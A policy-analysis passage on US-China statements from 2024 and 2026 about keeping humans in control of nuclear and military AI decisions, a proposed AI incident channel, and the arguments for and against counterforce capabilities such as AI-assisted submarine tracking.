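Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that he also said neither country seemed about to hand control to AI.

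The promise has no effect on the survivability of nuclear forces. After AI had located every enemy submarine, a president could personally order a disarming strike without breaking the promise. The promise might modestly reduce the danger that a vulnerable state automates its retaliation. Kimball wants a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and complains that there are no agreed definitions or ways to enforce the principle.

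In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on new ways for their countries to communicate. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for AI incidents, and a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

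If malicious software spread into a nuclear network by accident, the software's owner could use the incident channel to warn the other side before anyone mistook the accident for an attack. But a government that did so would have to admit it had lost control of the software, and perhaps reveal what the software was for. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

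Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke of "major military actions", which leaves it unclear whether the agreement covers smaller ones. China's official account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions or nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

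Xinhua also reports an intention to draw up an action plan on a relationship of "strategic stability". Nuclear specialists use that phrase to mean that neither side gains by striking first. The Chinese account uses it much more broadly, for a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity that also covers trade and drug control.

None of these public statements from 2024 or 2026 covers the survivability of nuclear forces, or mentions hunting submarines, tracking launchers or hacking command networks. The AI dialogue or the military memorandum could take up those subjects later, but a wider agreement looks unlikely for now. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

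### Should a state give up the ability to limit damage?

All these limits assume that a state is safer if its rivals are able to retaliate. Many American strategists disagree, or at least don't want to guarantee that ability. Deterrence may fail, and a president who believed that missiles were about to hit American cities would want to destroy as many as possible first. The United States has long kept this option open. Its 2013 guidance on using nuclear weapons said that it would maintain significant counterforce capabilities.

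Some also argue that the ability to find submarines and mobile launchers may prevent a war, as well as make one less destructive, by reassuring allies and deterring their attackers. Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, even though doing so could expose American cities to nuclear attack. That promise is easier to believe if the United States could destroy part of the attacker's force first.

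Whether counterforce reduces expected deaths depends on how many lives it would save in a war and how much it raises the chance of one. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 50 million people in a country without counterforce and 10 million in a country with it. If the yearly chance of war is 1% without counterforce, having it reduces expected deaths as long as the chance stays below 5%. But if counterforce would save only a fifth of those 50 million people, raising the chance to 1.25% would cancel the whole benefit.

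The case for counterforce is strongest against a small arsenal. Even a very successful strike on Russia would probably leave it enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Glaser and Fetter concluded in 2016 that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from a Chinese attack, because the benefits were small and the effort would increase pressure to escalate. China's force has grown greatly since then, which strengthens their argument.

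Limits on tracking missile launchers would be hard to extend to North Korea. Its arsenal is small enough for counterforce strikes to save many lives, so the United States has little interest in promising to leave its launchers alone. The United States could in principle accept limits with Russia and China while continuing to hunt for North Korean missiles. But radar satellites that watch North Korea also pass over China, and China would have only an American assurance that the software ignored Chinese launchers.
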